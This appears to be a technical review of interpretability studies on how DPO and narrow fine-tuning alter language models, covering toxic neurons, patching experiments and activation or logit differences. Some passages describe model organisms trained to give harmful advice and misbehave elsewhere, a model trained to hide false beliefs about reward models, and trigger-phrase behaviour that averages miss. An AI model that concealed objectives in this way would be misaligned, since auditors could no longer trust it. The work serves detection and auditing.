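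They also report an average norm difference below 0.00001, which suggests that the true changes were far smaller than 14%. This figure creates a problem for the offset explanation, depending on what it measures. GPT-2 Medium has 77,824 MLP neurons before the MLP of layer 19. Suppose they all have coefficients of −0.05 and all their value vectors shift in exactly the same direction, which is the most favourable case:

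| Meaning of 0.00001 | Shift per value vector | Largest total offset |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the change in a whole vector | 0.00001 | 0.04 |
| Size of the change in each entry | 0.00032 | 1.2 |

An offset of 0.04 is probably too small to matter. The training settings suggest that the larger figure is correct. With a learning rate of 0.000001, RMSprop moves each weight by roughly that amount per step, and 6,700 pairs in batches of four make almost 1,700 steps. For a vector with 1,024 entries to move only 0.00001 overall, each entry would have to finish less than a third of one step from where it began.

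Even an offset of 1.2 may not be enough to turn a neuron off, because the layer normalises its input and a small shift in a large stream has little effect. This calculation also leaves out shifts caused by changes in attention and by small changes in the coefficients of earlier neurons, which multiply full-length value vectors. Lee and colleagues compare directions using cosine similarity, which ignores length, so their results don't show what share of δ comes from the changed value vectors. One could measure that share by splitting each earlier neuron's change into a coefficient part and a vector part, then adding up how far each part moves the stream along δ.

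The unembedding matrix is another possible cause. Its norm difference was below 0.001, a limit a hundred times higher than the one for the other weights. GPT-2 normally uses the same matrix for its token embeddings, but those did not show this larger change, so either the training kept two copies or some processing before the comparison altered one of them. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) gives a reason to expect the unembedding matrix to change. In its analysis of one-token responses, DPO pushes the unembedding rows of the preferred and rejected tokens in exactly opposite directions.

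Such a change affects the output directly, without involving any toxic neuron. Before the learned gain is applied, the normalised final stream of GPT-2 Medium has a length of about 32. If a swear word's row moved a total distance of 0.001, the word's logit could change by at most about 0.03. If each of the row's 1,024 entries moved by 0.001, the logit could change by up to about 32 × 0.032 = 1, and a drop of that size would cut the word's odds by almost two thirds. Putting the original matrix back into the DPO model and measuring toxicity again would show how much the change to the matrix contributes to the drop in toxicity.

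### Does DPO always add a fixed offset?

Later work supports the idea of an offset in simple cases. When two continuations differ in a single next token, the gap between their log probabilities is the dot product of the final residual stream with the difference between the two tokens' unembedding rows. *MetaSteer* (2026) uses this identity and a local approximation from earlier work to model DPO as adding a roughly fixed direction to the final residual stream.

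A fixed direction works less well when preferences concern many things at once. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) computed one vector by averaging the difference in activations between preferred and rejected responses across 1,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a varied set of preferences about chat responses. It concludes that a single vector cannot represent preferences that depend so much on context. Lee and colleagues' pairs differ mainly in toxicity, so a single offset suits their data unusually well.

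### Wrappers and the KL term

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) also found that fine-tuning leaves old abilities in place, but describe a more local change in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They trained a small transformer to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning sets, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could take a shortcut by counting the a's and adding one.

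Models that had seen very little counting of b before fine-tuning did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from their residual streams. When the models were fine-tuned with a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored their ability to count a's and made them worse at the new task. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition on top of an existing ability a wrapper, and they often found it in the latter half of the model. Similarly, when models were fine-tuned to stop writing stories with plot twists, probes could still detect the twist.

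Lee and colleagues contrast these late, local wrappers with their own distributed offset, and conjecture that the KL term in preference training may explain the difference. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Many preference-training methods, unlike the usual forms of ordinary fine-tuning, penalise the divergence between the model's outputs and those of the original. In their view, this penalty discourages large changes to any one weight, so training makes small changes everywhere.

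The two studies measured different things, though. Lee and colleagues looked at which weights changed, while Jain and colleagues searched for neurons whose removal would restore the old ability. Fine-tuning could change every layer slightly even if its visible effect depends on a few neurons.

The DPO loss also has no separate KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL constraint is implicit in the use of the frozen model, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes β as the balance between reward and KL divergence. In the gradient, the frozen model affects only S(−z), which scales each preference pair's contribution, so it never pulls the weights back towards their starting values. A KL penalty applies to outputs rather than weights, so it does not by itself favour many small weight changes over a few large ones.

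Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* by counting how many weights stayed the same during training, to within 0.00001. In a reinforcement learning run on a Qwen model, 69.8% of weights were unchanged with a KL penalty and 68.8% without one. They also plotted the changes by layer for two models, one trained with DPO and the other with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that they list as having no KL term. In both models, the changes were spread over all layers, which counts against the idea that the penalty spreads them out.

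Mukherjee and colleagues found that the training data mattered much more. After DPO on text close to what the model would already write, 81.4% of weights were unchanged in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In another model, Zephyr, 7.7% were unchanged after DPO on less familiar text. Some of the unchanged weights may have had updates too small for their number format to represent, so these percentages partly reflect how small the changes were. The preferred texts in the toxicity study were GPT-2's own most likely continuations, so familiar data is a plausible reason for its small weight changes. The low learning rate is another, since Jain and colleagues found that higher rates did more to alter what their models had learned before fine-tuning.

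## How much of the change in behaviour do the readable neurons explain?

Neurons with toxic words among their top ten tokens account for about a fifth of DPO's effect on toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, and 2% or less in three larger models. Yang and colleagues measured this to test Lee and colleagues' explanation that DPO works by making toxic neurons less active. Yang and colleagues, who include Andrew Lee from the earlier study, call that explanation incomplete.

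### Patching the toxic neurons

Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B with DPO on the preference pairs from the earlier study, and trained a toxicity probe for each model. They selected the 256 neurons whose value vectors had the highest cosine similarity with the probe, and a smaller set whose top ten tokens included at least one toxic word, as judged by GPT-4o. They then set the selected neurons' coefficients in the base model to their post-DPO averages over 1,199 toxic prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt. They scored the resulting text with Detoxify, an automated classifier.

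| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of the base model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Toxicity after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Toxicity with the 256 neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's reduction | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Neurons with toxic top tokens | 59 | 7 | 3 | 14 |
| Toxicity with those neurons patched | 0.479 | 0.491 | 0.487 | 0.505 |
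| Share of DPO's reduction | 19.7% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

In GPT-2, for example, DPO lowers toxicity from 0.545 to 0.210, a drop of 0.335. Patching the 256 neurons lowers it from 0.545 to 0.465, a drop of 0.080, which is 23.9% of the drop from DPO. The share for Mistral is less certain, because Yang and colleagues elsewhere give its toxicity after DPO as 0.221, which would raise the share to 18.2%. The smallest shares come from differences of 0.001 to 0.005 in the average score, which are too small to distinguish from no effect without error bars.

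In GPT-2, the 59 readable neurons account for most of the reduction in toxicity achieved with all 256. In Mistral, the 14 readable neurons lower toxicity by only 0.002, while the full set lowers it by 0.052. Nearly all of Mistral's effect therefore seems to come from neurons that point in the toxic direction but have no toxic word in their top ten tokens. The top-ten rule is also stricter for models with larger vocabularies. Gemma has about five times as many tokens as GPT-2, so a swear word must outrank more of them to reach the top ten.

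The selection also misses many neurons that can promote toxic words in the gated models, because the sign of a value vector is arbitrary in these models. A neuron whose vector points away from the probe promotes toxic words whenever its coefficient is negative. For example, the top tokens for neuron 7822 in layer 14 of Gemma are swear words when the vector's sign is reversed. Ranking neurons by absolute cosine similarity would include these cases. If they matter as much as the 256 neurons already tested, the share of the change explained in Gemma might rise from 2.5% to about 5%, which is still small.

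The GPT-2 result also doesn't apply exactly to the model that Lee and colleagues analysed. Yang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher and added a separate KL penalty, so their model's weights may have changed more, and in different places. An earlier version of their study, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, switched off the most toxic neurons and attributed 31.8% of the reduction to toxic neurons. Switching a neuron off usually changes it more than DPO does, which may explain the higher figure.

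### The four groups

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues measured how far each neuron's contribution fell along the direction of the probe, W:

reduction_i = (m_base v_base − m_DPO v_DPO) · W / |W|

Depending on the model, 52% to 58% of neurons contributed less to toxicity after DPO than before, and the rest contributed more. Since the value vectors hardly changed, almost all of these changes came from the coefficients.

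Yang and colleagues divided the neurons with a positive reduction into four groups, according to whether their value vectors point towards toxicity (T) or away from it (A, for anti-toxic) and whether their coefficients before DPO were positive (P) or negative (N).

| Group | Contribution before DPO | Change in coefficient | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP | towards toxicity | falls | pushes less towards toxicity |
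| AN | towards toxicity | rises | pushes less towards toxicity |
| TN | away from toxicity | falls | pushes more away from toxicity |
| AP | away from toxicity | rises | pushes more away from toxicity |

The AN group is the least intuitive. Suppose a value vector has a dot product of −0.5 with the probe direction and its coefficient is −0.2. The neuron adds (−0.2) × (−0.5) = 0.1 in the toxic direction. If DPO raises the coefficient to −0.1, the neuron adds 0.05. Yang and colleagues describe rising coefficients in both the AN and AP groups as promoting "anti-toxicity", but an AN neuron whose coefficient stays negative still adds to the toxic direction, just less than before.

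The gated models have only two distinct kinds of neurons, because the arbitrary sign of a neuron's value vector decides whether it counts as TP or AN, or whether it counts as TN or AP. As expected, the groups in each pair are about the same size. In Mistral, TP and AN make up 29.7% and 29.8% of the neurons with a positive reduction, and TN and AP make up 20.3% and 20.2%. The pairs in Llama and Gemma also match to within 0.2 percentage points. GPT-2 has no such symmetry, and since most of its coefficients are negative, AN and TN account for 90% of the total.

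Yang and colleagues then patched the groups into the base models, adding one group at a time:

| Toxicity score | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| TP patched | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| TP and AN | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| TP, AN and TN | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| All four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
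| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

Patching all four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. The patching also made the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences less like the originals. The F1 score, which measures word overlap, fell from 0.193 to 0.170 in GPT-2 and from 0.225 to 0.207 in Llama, whereas DPO barely changed it.

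### Were the groups bound to work?

Yang and colleagues chose the groups after seeing how DPO had changed each neuron, which makes the result less surprising. Suppose some neurons together lower the toxicity projection by 60 units and the others raise it by 50. DPO's net effect is a reduction of 10, but patching only the neurons that lower the projection reduces it by 60, six times as much. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the other neurons is probably why their patch can outperform DPO.

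Patching only the neurons that contributed more to toxicity after DPO raised toxicity in all four models, to 0.853 in GPT-2. This is good evidence that a neuron's projection onto the probe helps predict its effect on the text. However, GPT-2's log perplexity also rose from 3.08 to 6.05, so it was a much worse language model after patching. The paper doesn't report the obvious next test, patching both sets together to see whether the result matches DPO.

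Whether coefficients rise or fall within each group also follows from how the groups were selected. If a value vector points towards toxicity and its projection falls, its coefficient must have fallen, and random changes would produce the same four groups. Across all neurons, the correlation between the change in a neuron's coefficient and its alignment with the probe was only 0.001 to 0.004. Yang and colleagues describe the changes as largely random. DPO's effect along this direction is therefore a small imbalance among many changes that mostly cancel, and sorting those changes into four groups does not explain the imbalance.

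A further experiment partly avoids the selection problem. Yang and colleagues changed coefficients in the base model without using any information from the DPO model. In 55% of the neurons in each group, they weakened contributions that pointed towards toxicity by 1% and strengthened those that pointed away from it by 1%. Toxicity fell to 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, matching or beating DPO in every case. This shows that many tiny changes can be enough, but not that DPO produces the same pattern. They also chose the settings by comparing results with DPO's, and the experiment has no control with a random direction in place of the probe.

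### One toxicity direction or several?

Toxicity may not correspond to a single direction. Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2, extracted from 128 toxic value vectors. The top tokens were swear words for one, milder insults for another and sexual terms for the third. But 74.7% of all value vectors pointed towards at least one direction and away from another, so the team couldn't sort neurons into consistent groups and returned to the single probe.

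That percentage is almost exactly what chance would give. If each of three signs is equally likely to be positive or negative, they won't all match in six of the eight possible combinations, or 75%. This suggests that a typical value vector has no particular relation to toxicity and falls on one side of the probe by chance. Its contribution can still move the residual stream along the probe direction, but we learn little about the neuron's usual function by calling it "toxic-aligned".

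Yang and colleagues also use a probe from the final layer for neurons in every layer. An early neuron's contribution along the probe's direction reaches the output unless later layers cancel it, so the projection reasonably measures the neuron's direct effect but misses its indirect effect through later layers. The measured changes were negligible in roughly the first ten layers and tended to grow afterwards, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that using a final-layer probe may partly explain this.

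Early layers may also matter. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) compared five models' activations on toxic and neutral prompts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the differences were especially strong in the first few MLP layers. When they used gradients instead, they found the strongest signals in early layers of TinyLlama but in late layers of Llama-3.2-3B. The activation comparison measures how a model responds to toxic text, which may differ from how it produces such text.

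### Problems with patching averages

Replacing a neuron's coefficient with its average reproduces the effect of DPO, but it also removes the coefficient's variation from token to token. For example, a neuron with a coefficient of 3 on one token in twenty and zero on the rest has an average of 0.15. Fixing the coefficient at 0.15 removes the peak, which could prevent a swear word even if DPO never changed the neuron. Patching in the base model's averages would show how much of the patch's effect comes from removing this variation.

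The reported results make it unclear exactly how Yang and colleagues applied the patch. The four groups contain 58% of GPT-2's neurons, and holding that many coefficients constant should make the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, but log perplexity stayed at 3.08. The patch may have shifted each coefficient by the average change instead of holding it constant. It is also unclear how they applied the 1% edit. In GPT-2, applying it to the least active neurons reduced toxicity to 0.111, a larger reduction than from applying it to the neurons closest to the probe. One per cent of a coefficient near zero is almost nothing, so a fixed step of 0.01 would fit this result better than the published formula.

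The order of patching also affects how much each group appears to contribute. In Llama, the first group lowered toxicity by 0.008 and the last by 0.113, although all four account for similar shares of the fall in projection. This is probably because the models always chose the most likely next token, so small changes to the logits don't affect the text until a different token becomes the most likely. Earlier patches bring the logits closer to that point, so later patches appear to contribute more. The same threshold could make the 256 toxic neurons look less important when patched alone. Restoring their original coefficients in the DPO model would test this.

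Comparing the candidates with random neurons would also help. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, uses a stricter test. It replaces each candidate's activation with its average on a held-out set of safe queries, and compares the effect with that of patching 300 control neurons distributed over the layers in the same proportions as the candidates. It then repeats the search to find neurons that compensate when others are patched, because a neuron can appear unimportant when another has taken over its role.

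### What remains of the earlier explanation?

The original finding that the toxic value vectors remain largely intact holds up in GPT-2 and in the three larger models. Patching the toxic neurons also lowered toxicity in GPT-2, which supports the original claim that making them less active contributes to the effect. But it isn't the main cause, even in GPT-2. Most of GPT-2's 100 most toxic-aligned neurons had slightly negative average coefficients both before and after DPO, so few of them were strongly active to begin with.

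The claim that DPO leaves the model able to produce abuse also still holds. Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons in the DPO model by ten. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about the original GPT-2's level, while perplexity hardly changed. A few readable neurons can therefore be enough to bring toxic output back. But a tenfold increase is far larger than needed to undo DPO's effect on those seven neurons, so the result doesn't show that DPO worked by suppressing them.

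A distributed offset remains plausible, but the patching results suggest that much of the effect bypasses the toxic neurons, since small changes in many contributions can lower the logits of toxic words directly. Lee and colleagues had proposed that the offset moves the residual stream away from inputs that activate those neurons.

### Neurons chosen by how much they changed

If readable top tokens are a poor guide, one can instead rank neurons by how much their coefficients change. Chen, Wang and colleagues did this for Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024). They compared instruction-tuned versions with copies that had also undergone DPO for harmlessness. They ran both versions on the same text and calculated the root mean square difference between each neuron's coefficients in the two.

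They then patched the 20,000 neurons with the largest differences, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total, while the version without DPO wrote answers. Before each new token, they ran the DPO model on the text so far and copied over those neurons' current coefficients. This preserves how each coefficient varies with context, which a fixed average would not. Another model scored the answers, giving lower scores to safer text.

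| Cost on the BeaverTails test | Llama-2 | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | −2.4 | −7.6 | −8.2 |
| 20,000 neurons patched | −12.0 | −13.3 | −12.6 |
| After DPO | −11.8 | −13.5 | −13.6 |
| Share of DPO's improvement | 102% | 97% | 81% |

Chen and colleagues report recovering more than 90% of DPO's safety performance, apparently by comparing the scores themselves. The figure for Gemma is lower when measured as a share of DPO's improvement. The same calculation gives 81%, 82% and 71% on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer had no effect.

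None of the ten top-ranked value vectors that Chen and colleagues list for Llama-2 has a recognisable safety theme. One promotes words such as "sugar" and "mouth", another conjunctions, and a third closing brackets. Someone looking for refusals or warnings in the token lists would have passed over all ten. But Chen and colleagues read only the top of each token list, and in a gated model the bottom matters as much.

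These neurons aren't specific to safety either. About 15,000 of them also ranked among the most changed after DPO for helpfulness. Giving these shared neurons their coefficients from the helpfulness model made the safety-trained models more helpful but less safe, raising their cost scores by 2.8 to 9.7. The same neurons can therefore serve different preferences depending on their coefficients, which a fixed list of tokens cannot show.

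The comparison with the toxic-neuron results has limits. Twenty thousand neurons are about 80 times as many as 256, so we would expect them to account for more of the effect. Chen and colleagues also trained with (IA)³, which learned only a scaling factor for each MLP activation, so DPO could act only through the coefficients. Their random sets were matched to the selected neurons by layer but not by activity, and neurons with large coefficients have more room to change. The clearest test would compare equally large sets of neurons from the same model, one chosen by top tokens, one by probe alignment and one by measured change.

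*The Anatomy of Alignment* reports a similar result for sparse-autoencoder features, which are easier to name than neurons. An adapter trained on preference data to adjust these features relied more on features for style and formatting than on features for concepts such as honesty. So even when the units are readable, choosing them by the intended purpose of the training could miss what the model learned.

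### Many neurons, but few directions?

Work on other methods suggests that preference training doesn't have to make changes as diffuse as DPO's. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) compares DPO with NPO, which trains only on rejected texts, and with a new method, REPO. DPO and NPO made small changes across many tokens and layers. REPO's changes were concentrated in the deeper layers and occurred almost entirely at the toxic tokens. Selecting neurons by their toxic top tokens may therefore work better on a model trained with REPO than on one trained with DPO, but this needs a patching test.

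Two other studies describe the changes from preference training as more concentrated. *Alignment may be localized* reports that copying a small group of mid-layer activations from a preference-tuned model into its base model makes the base model's responses closer to what people prefer. Keeping only a few directions of those activations preserves nearly the full effect. *D-STEER* (Raina et al., 2025) finds that a single direction dominates in the upper layers after DPO.

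These findings don't contradict those of Yang and colleagues. A change can involve few directions and still be spread over thousands of neurons, each adding a little in the same direction. Patching mid-layer activations also doesn't show where the change began.

DPO's training signal need not affect most weights. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that for individual preference pairs, more than 90% of the gradient entries are near zero in models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred text alone, the figure is 4% to 20%. The preferred and rejected texts often share many tokens, whose gradients cancel. But different pairs can affect different weights, and changing a few weights in an early layer can alter coefficients throughout the later layers.

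Words may still help to identify the direction of a change, even when they are a poor guide to which neurons produce it. In a final version of their editing experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the probe with the average embedding of five swear words minus that of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". Using this direction to edit 60% of the neurons in each group by 1% lowered toxicity to 0.238 in GPT-2, 0.258 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.162 in Mistral. The edit was slightly less effective than DPO in GPT-2 and Llama and more effective in Gemma and Mistral, but F1 fell in all four models.

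## Can the difference between two models' activations be read as words?

The difference can often be read as words, provided the fine-tuning data all concern one narrow subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues subtracted the base model's residual stream from the fine-tuned model's on random web text. The words they read from the result revealed the fine-tuning subject, even though the web text was unrelated to it. For example, a model trained on false tips for baking cakes gave "Culinary" and "masterful". They found no clear words of this kind when a base model had been turned into a general chat assistant.

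### How the Activation Difference Lens works

The method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which Minder and colleagues call the Activation Difference Lens, compares the two models on the first five tokens of 10,000 texts. For each position j, it takes the residual streams at the middle layer and computes

δ_j = average over the texts of (x_ft − x_base)

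Much of the residual stream reflects the text and is nearly the same in both models, so the subtraction removes it. Averaging then removes most of the changes that depend on the particular text. The remainder is what fine-tuning adds to the stream regardless of the text.

The logit lens is one way to turn δ_j into words. Because the models in this study use RMSNorm, the reading depends only on the direction of δ_j. A negligible difference therefore produces the same tokens, with the same probabilities, as a large difference in the same direction.

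The other way is Patchscope, which uses the model's own later layers to interpret the vector. It comes from Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, a general framework for copying a vector from one run of a model into another run, on a different prompt and possibly at a different layer, to see what the model then outputs. The logit lens is the special case in which the vector goes straight to the last layer. Minder and colleagues produce their reading in three steps:

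1. They write a prompt that repeats words, with lines such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", and end it with a question mark.
2. They run the fine-tuned model on this prompt and, at the middle layer, replace the residual stream at the question mark with λδ_j, where λ is a scaling factor.
3. They let the remaining layers run as usual and record the probabilities for the next token.

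If the later layers treat the inserted vector as a word, the pattern in the prompt leads the model to repeat that word. The example words sometimes also appear in the results, so Minder and colleagues use three prompts with different examples and keep only tokens that rank in the top 16,384 for all three. To set λ, they scale δ_j to the typical length of a residual stream vector at that layer and try 30 multiples, from 0.5 to 200. GPT-5-mini then chooses the multiple that gives the largest set of related tokens.

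This procedure could find words that δ_j doesn't contain, because it favours tidy lists and runs on the fine-tuned model, whose later layers might supply words from the training data by themselves. The control with the base model's average activations is therefore especially important. For a Gemma model trained on false facts about code comments, the first position gave many programming words even with the base model's activations, so Minder and colleagues left that position out of their summary.

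They also use δ_j for steering, adding a multiple of it to the residual stream at every position while the fine-tuned model generates text. They chose the largest multiple that kept the text coherent. When they asked a model trained to express a love of cats for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote "a cozy cat coffee". Across the test models, steering made answers to ordinary requests much more like the fine-tuning data, so the direction affects what the model writes, at least when amplified.

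### What the readings revealed

Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms, which are models that researchers fine-tune to have a known unusual property. The 33 come from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

| Training data | What the model learned | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | False facts, for example about baking or a drug approval | 20 |
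| Harmful advice on medicine, extreme sports or finance | To give such advice, and to behave badly in other areas too | 6 |
| Sequences of numbers | To love cats | 1 |
| A word-guessing game | To give hints about "smile", "leaf" or "gold" without saying the word | 6 |

GPT-5-mini judged which of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training, and Minder and colleagues reported the result for the best of the five positions. With Patchscope, 20% to 80% of the tokens were relevant, depending on the model and the kind of training. The logit lens showed the same pattern, but smaller shares of its tokens were relevant. A model trained on risky financial advice had "stocks", "options" and "investments" near the top of its Patchscope list. The cat-loving model had "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although its training data contained only numbers.

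Two other language models repeated the judging. The three judges agreed only moderately on individual tokens, and GPT-5-mini labeled the most tokens relevant. But all three labeled far more tokens relevant in the activation differences than in either model's average activations.

To test whether the readings are useful, Minder and colleagues gave them to an automated investigator based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model's fine-tuning was for. It could also ask the base and fine-tuned models a limited number of questions. A second investigator could ask questions but did not get the readings. Another language model graded both investigators' answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right subject and 4 required specific details.

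| Investigator | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| With the readings, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| With the readings, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Without the readings, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The readings clearly helped, but the ratio Minder and colleagues give, that the investigator was over 30 times better at identifying details with them, is unreliable. The success rate without the readings was one per cent, which is less than one of the 33 models, so it probably counts individual runs, of which there were five per model. One more success without the readings would change the ratio a lot. The investigator also received examples of steered text along with the tokens, so these results don't show how much the tokens helped on their own.

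### Why the first token is different

A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the residual stream at the first position doesn't depend on the rest of the text. Gemma and Llama models normally start every text with the same special marker, so the difference at the first position is the same in all 10,000 texts, and averaging it has no effect.

The first token also tends to become an attention sink. An attention head's weights over the tokens it can attend to must add up to 1, so even when none of those tokens is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere. Many models learn to put it on the first token, where the residual stream vector then grows unusually long. Even a small proportional change to such a long vector produces a large difference, which would dominate an average over all positions. Minder and colleagues therefore analyse each position separately and leave out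 the first three tokens when calculating the typical length of a residual stream vector.

No single position was best for every model. When the analysis was extended to the first 128 tokens, the later positions still carried some information about the training, but generally less than the earlier ones.

### Why narrow training leaves a constant bias

Minder and colleagues think the bias is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes whatever the text. The training data contains no text on other subjects, where doing so could raise the loss.

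This fits the update formula of Katz and colleagues, in which the changes that training examples have in common add up while the rest partly cancel. Documents about cakes all push the model towards baking words, and its weights can turn that shared push into a nearly constant bias by responding to parts of the residual stream that hardly vary between texts.

Minder and colleagues tested the overfitting explanation by replacing only the part of the fine-tuned model's stream that lies along δ:

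x_new = P x_base + (I − P) x_ft, where P = δδᵀ / |δ|²

P keeps the part of a vector along δ, and I − P keeps the rest. Replacing the part along δ increased the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested, so the direction was helping the models predict those documents. On ordinary text, it reduced the loss in Qwen and Llama, as expected if the bias were overfitting. In Gemma, it increased the loss slightly, about as much as replacing control directions did. The control directions were differences between pairs of real activations, because a random direction might not affect later layers.

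If the cause is a lack of variety, adding unrelated text to the training data should weaken the bias. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents with false facts and added up to 80,000 ordinary web documents. Even 4,000 made the traces much weaker. With equal numbers of the two kinds of document, the investigator's average grade never rose above 2. But some of the models also learned the false facts less well. In Llama 3.2 1B, the first 4,000 web documents reduced the bias to the level of the controls, but also removed some of the model's belief in the false facts. The traces may therefore have weakened partly because the models learned less.

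Adding unrelated chat data weakened the constant bias in the models trained on harmful advice, but they still behaved badly outside the area of their training. So this behaviour doesn't depend entirely on a strong constant bias.

### Are these models good stand-ins for ordinary post-training?

Researchers often test interpretability methods on model organisms because they already know the right answer. If narrow training makes that answer unusually easy to read, a method could do well on these tests but fail on a model trained on many kinds of data.

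Minder and colleagues found signs of this when they compared the base and chat versions of three models. The tokens from the activation differences were no more relevant to chat training than the control tokens, except at one position in Qwen3 1.7B. There the judge accepted as relevant seven Chinese phrases with meanings such as "on this basis" and "under the condition", which may have nothing to do with chat. This is weaker evidence than the other tests provide, because the developers' training data weren't available and the judge had only a general description of chat training. Chat training also covers a broad mixture of tasks, so it has no single subject that a list of words could identify.

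The narrow bias is strong enough to detect even when the difference also includes all of the chat training. Minder and colleagues subtracted the original base models' activations from those of chat models they had further trained on false facts, and the investigator did about as well as before. They recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training of model organisms, as long as the models still learn what they are supposed to.

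### What an average hides

An averaged difference mainly shows changes that occur on every text. Suppose fine-tuning adds a constant vector of length 0.5 to the residual stream, and also a vector of length 10 on one text in 1,000. The second change contributes only 0.01 to the average, one fiftieth as much as the first, although it may matter far more when it occurs. If a model behaves differently only after a secret phrase, and the sample doesn't include that phrase, the average won't show the change. Changes that point in opposite directions on different texts can also cancel out.

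The average doesn't show which neurons caused the shift either. It combines the changes in all attention and MLP outputs up to that layer, and many different sets of changes have the same sum. A few neurons might write "cake" directly, or thousands might each add a little, as in the offset Lee and colleagues describe in GPT-2. One could tell these cases apart by projecting each neuron's change onto δ and using the results to choose which neurons to patch, much as Yang and colleagues did with their toxicity probe.

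### Comparing the final logits instead

If the aim is only to find out what a model learned, the residual stream may not be necessary. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' outputs directly. For each token w after a piece of text x, they compute the difference in logits:

Δ_w(x) = s_w,ft(x) − s_w,base(x)

The method picks the 100 tokens whose logits increase most at each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, then ranks tokens by how often they were picked. Log probabilities give the same ranking, because the softmax normaliser shifts the differences for all tokens in a given context by the same amount.

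In a Qwen3 1.7B model trained on the false baking tips, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. An increase of 2.94 multiplies the odds of "cake" by about 19 relative to a token whose logit hasn't changed. If "cake" had a one-in-a-million chance of coming next, that chance would rise to only about one in 50,000, so someone who only reads the model's answers could easily miss the change.

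Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on versions of this model with different amounts of ordinary text in the training data. At every ratio, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens, and an automated investigator got better grades with it. But they used the logit lens reading of the older method, which is weaker than Patchscope, and tested only one false subject in one model. Minder and Dumas worked on both studies, so a setup mistake is unlikely to explain the older method's worse results.

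The earlier study supports this. Minder and colleagues repeated their analysis at four depths in two models and found that the tokens became more relevant closer to the output, with the largest increase at the last layer. Steering worked best from the middle layer. So the internal difference is still useful for changing what a model does, but the final logits seem to be a better source of words.

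The results also depend on how the method combines contexts. Kocher and colleagues report that averaging the logit differences across contexts often gave noisy results or none. Counting in how many contexts a token is among the 100 largest increases stops a few extreme values from dominating the list, but still favours changes that occur in many contexts.

### Finding several hidden habits at once

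Kocher and colleagues also tried Diff Mining on a harder case, a Llama 3.3 70B model that other researchers had trained to believe 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, and then to hide this. One claim was that reward models rate recipes higher if they contain chocolate. In the list of tokens that Diff Mining produced, "AI" came first, "Kotlin" (a programming language that features in another claim) fifth, and "chocolate" eighth. They linked tokens in the list to at least a third of the claims.

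This count is probably too high. The tokens were matched to the claims with the full list of claims in view, and the 52 claims cover so many subjects that ordinary words such as "math", "population" and "Tech" each match one. Counting matches for a random list of equally common words would show how many to expect by chance. A token also reveals little more than the subject of a claim. "Chocolate" gives an investigator a subject to ask about, but not the claim that chocolate improves a recipe's rating.

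The choice of text affected which claims appeared. On a multilingual dataset, "color" moved to the top of the list, which fits a claim that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word. On school mathematics problems, "odds" came fourth, which fits a claim about how to write probabilities. Neither word was among the top tokens on ordinary web text. Comparing the models on several kinds of text therefore recovers some of their context-dependent behaviour, but only if one of the texts happens to trigger it.

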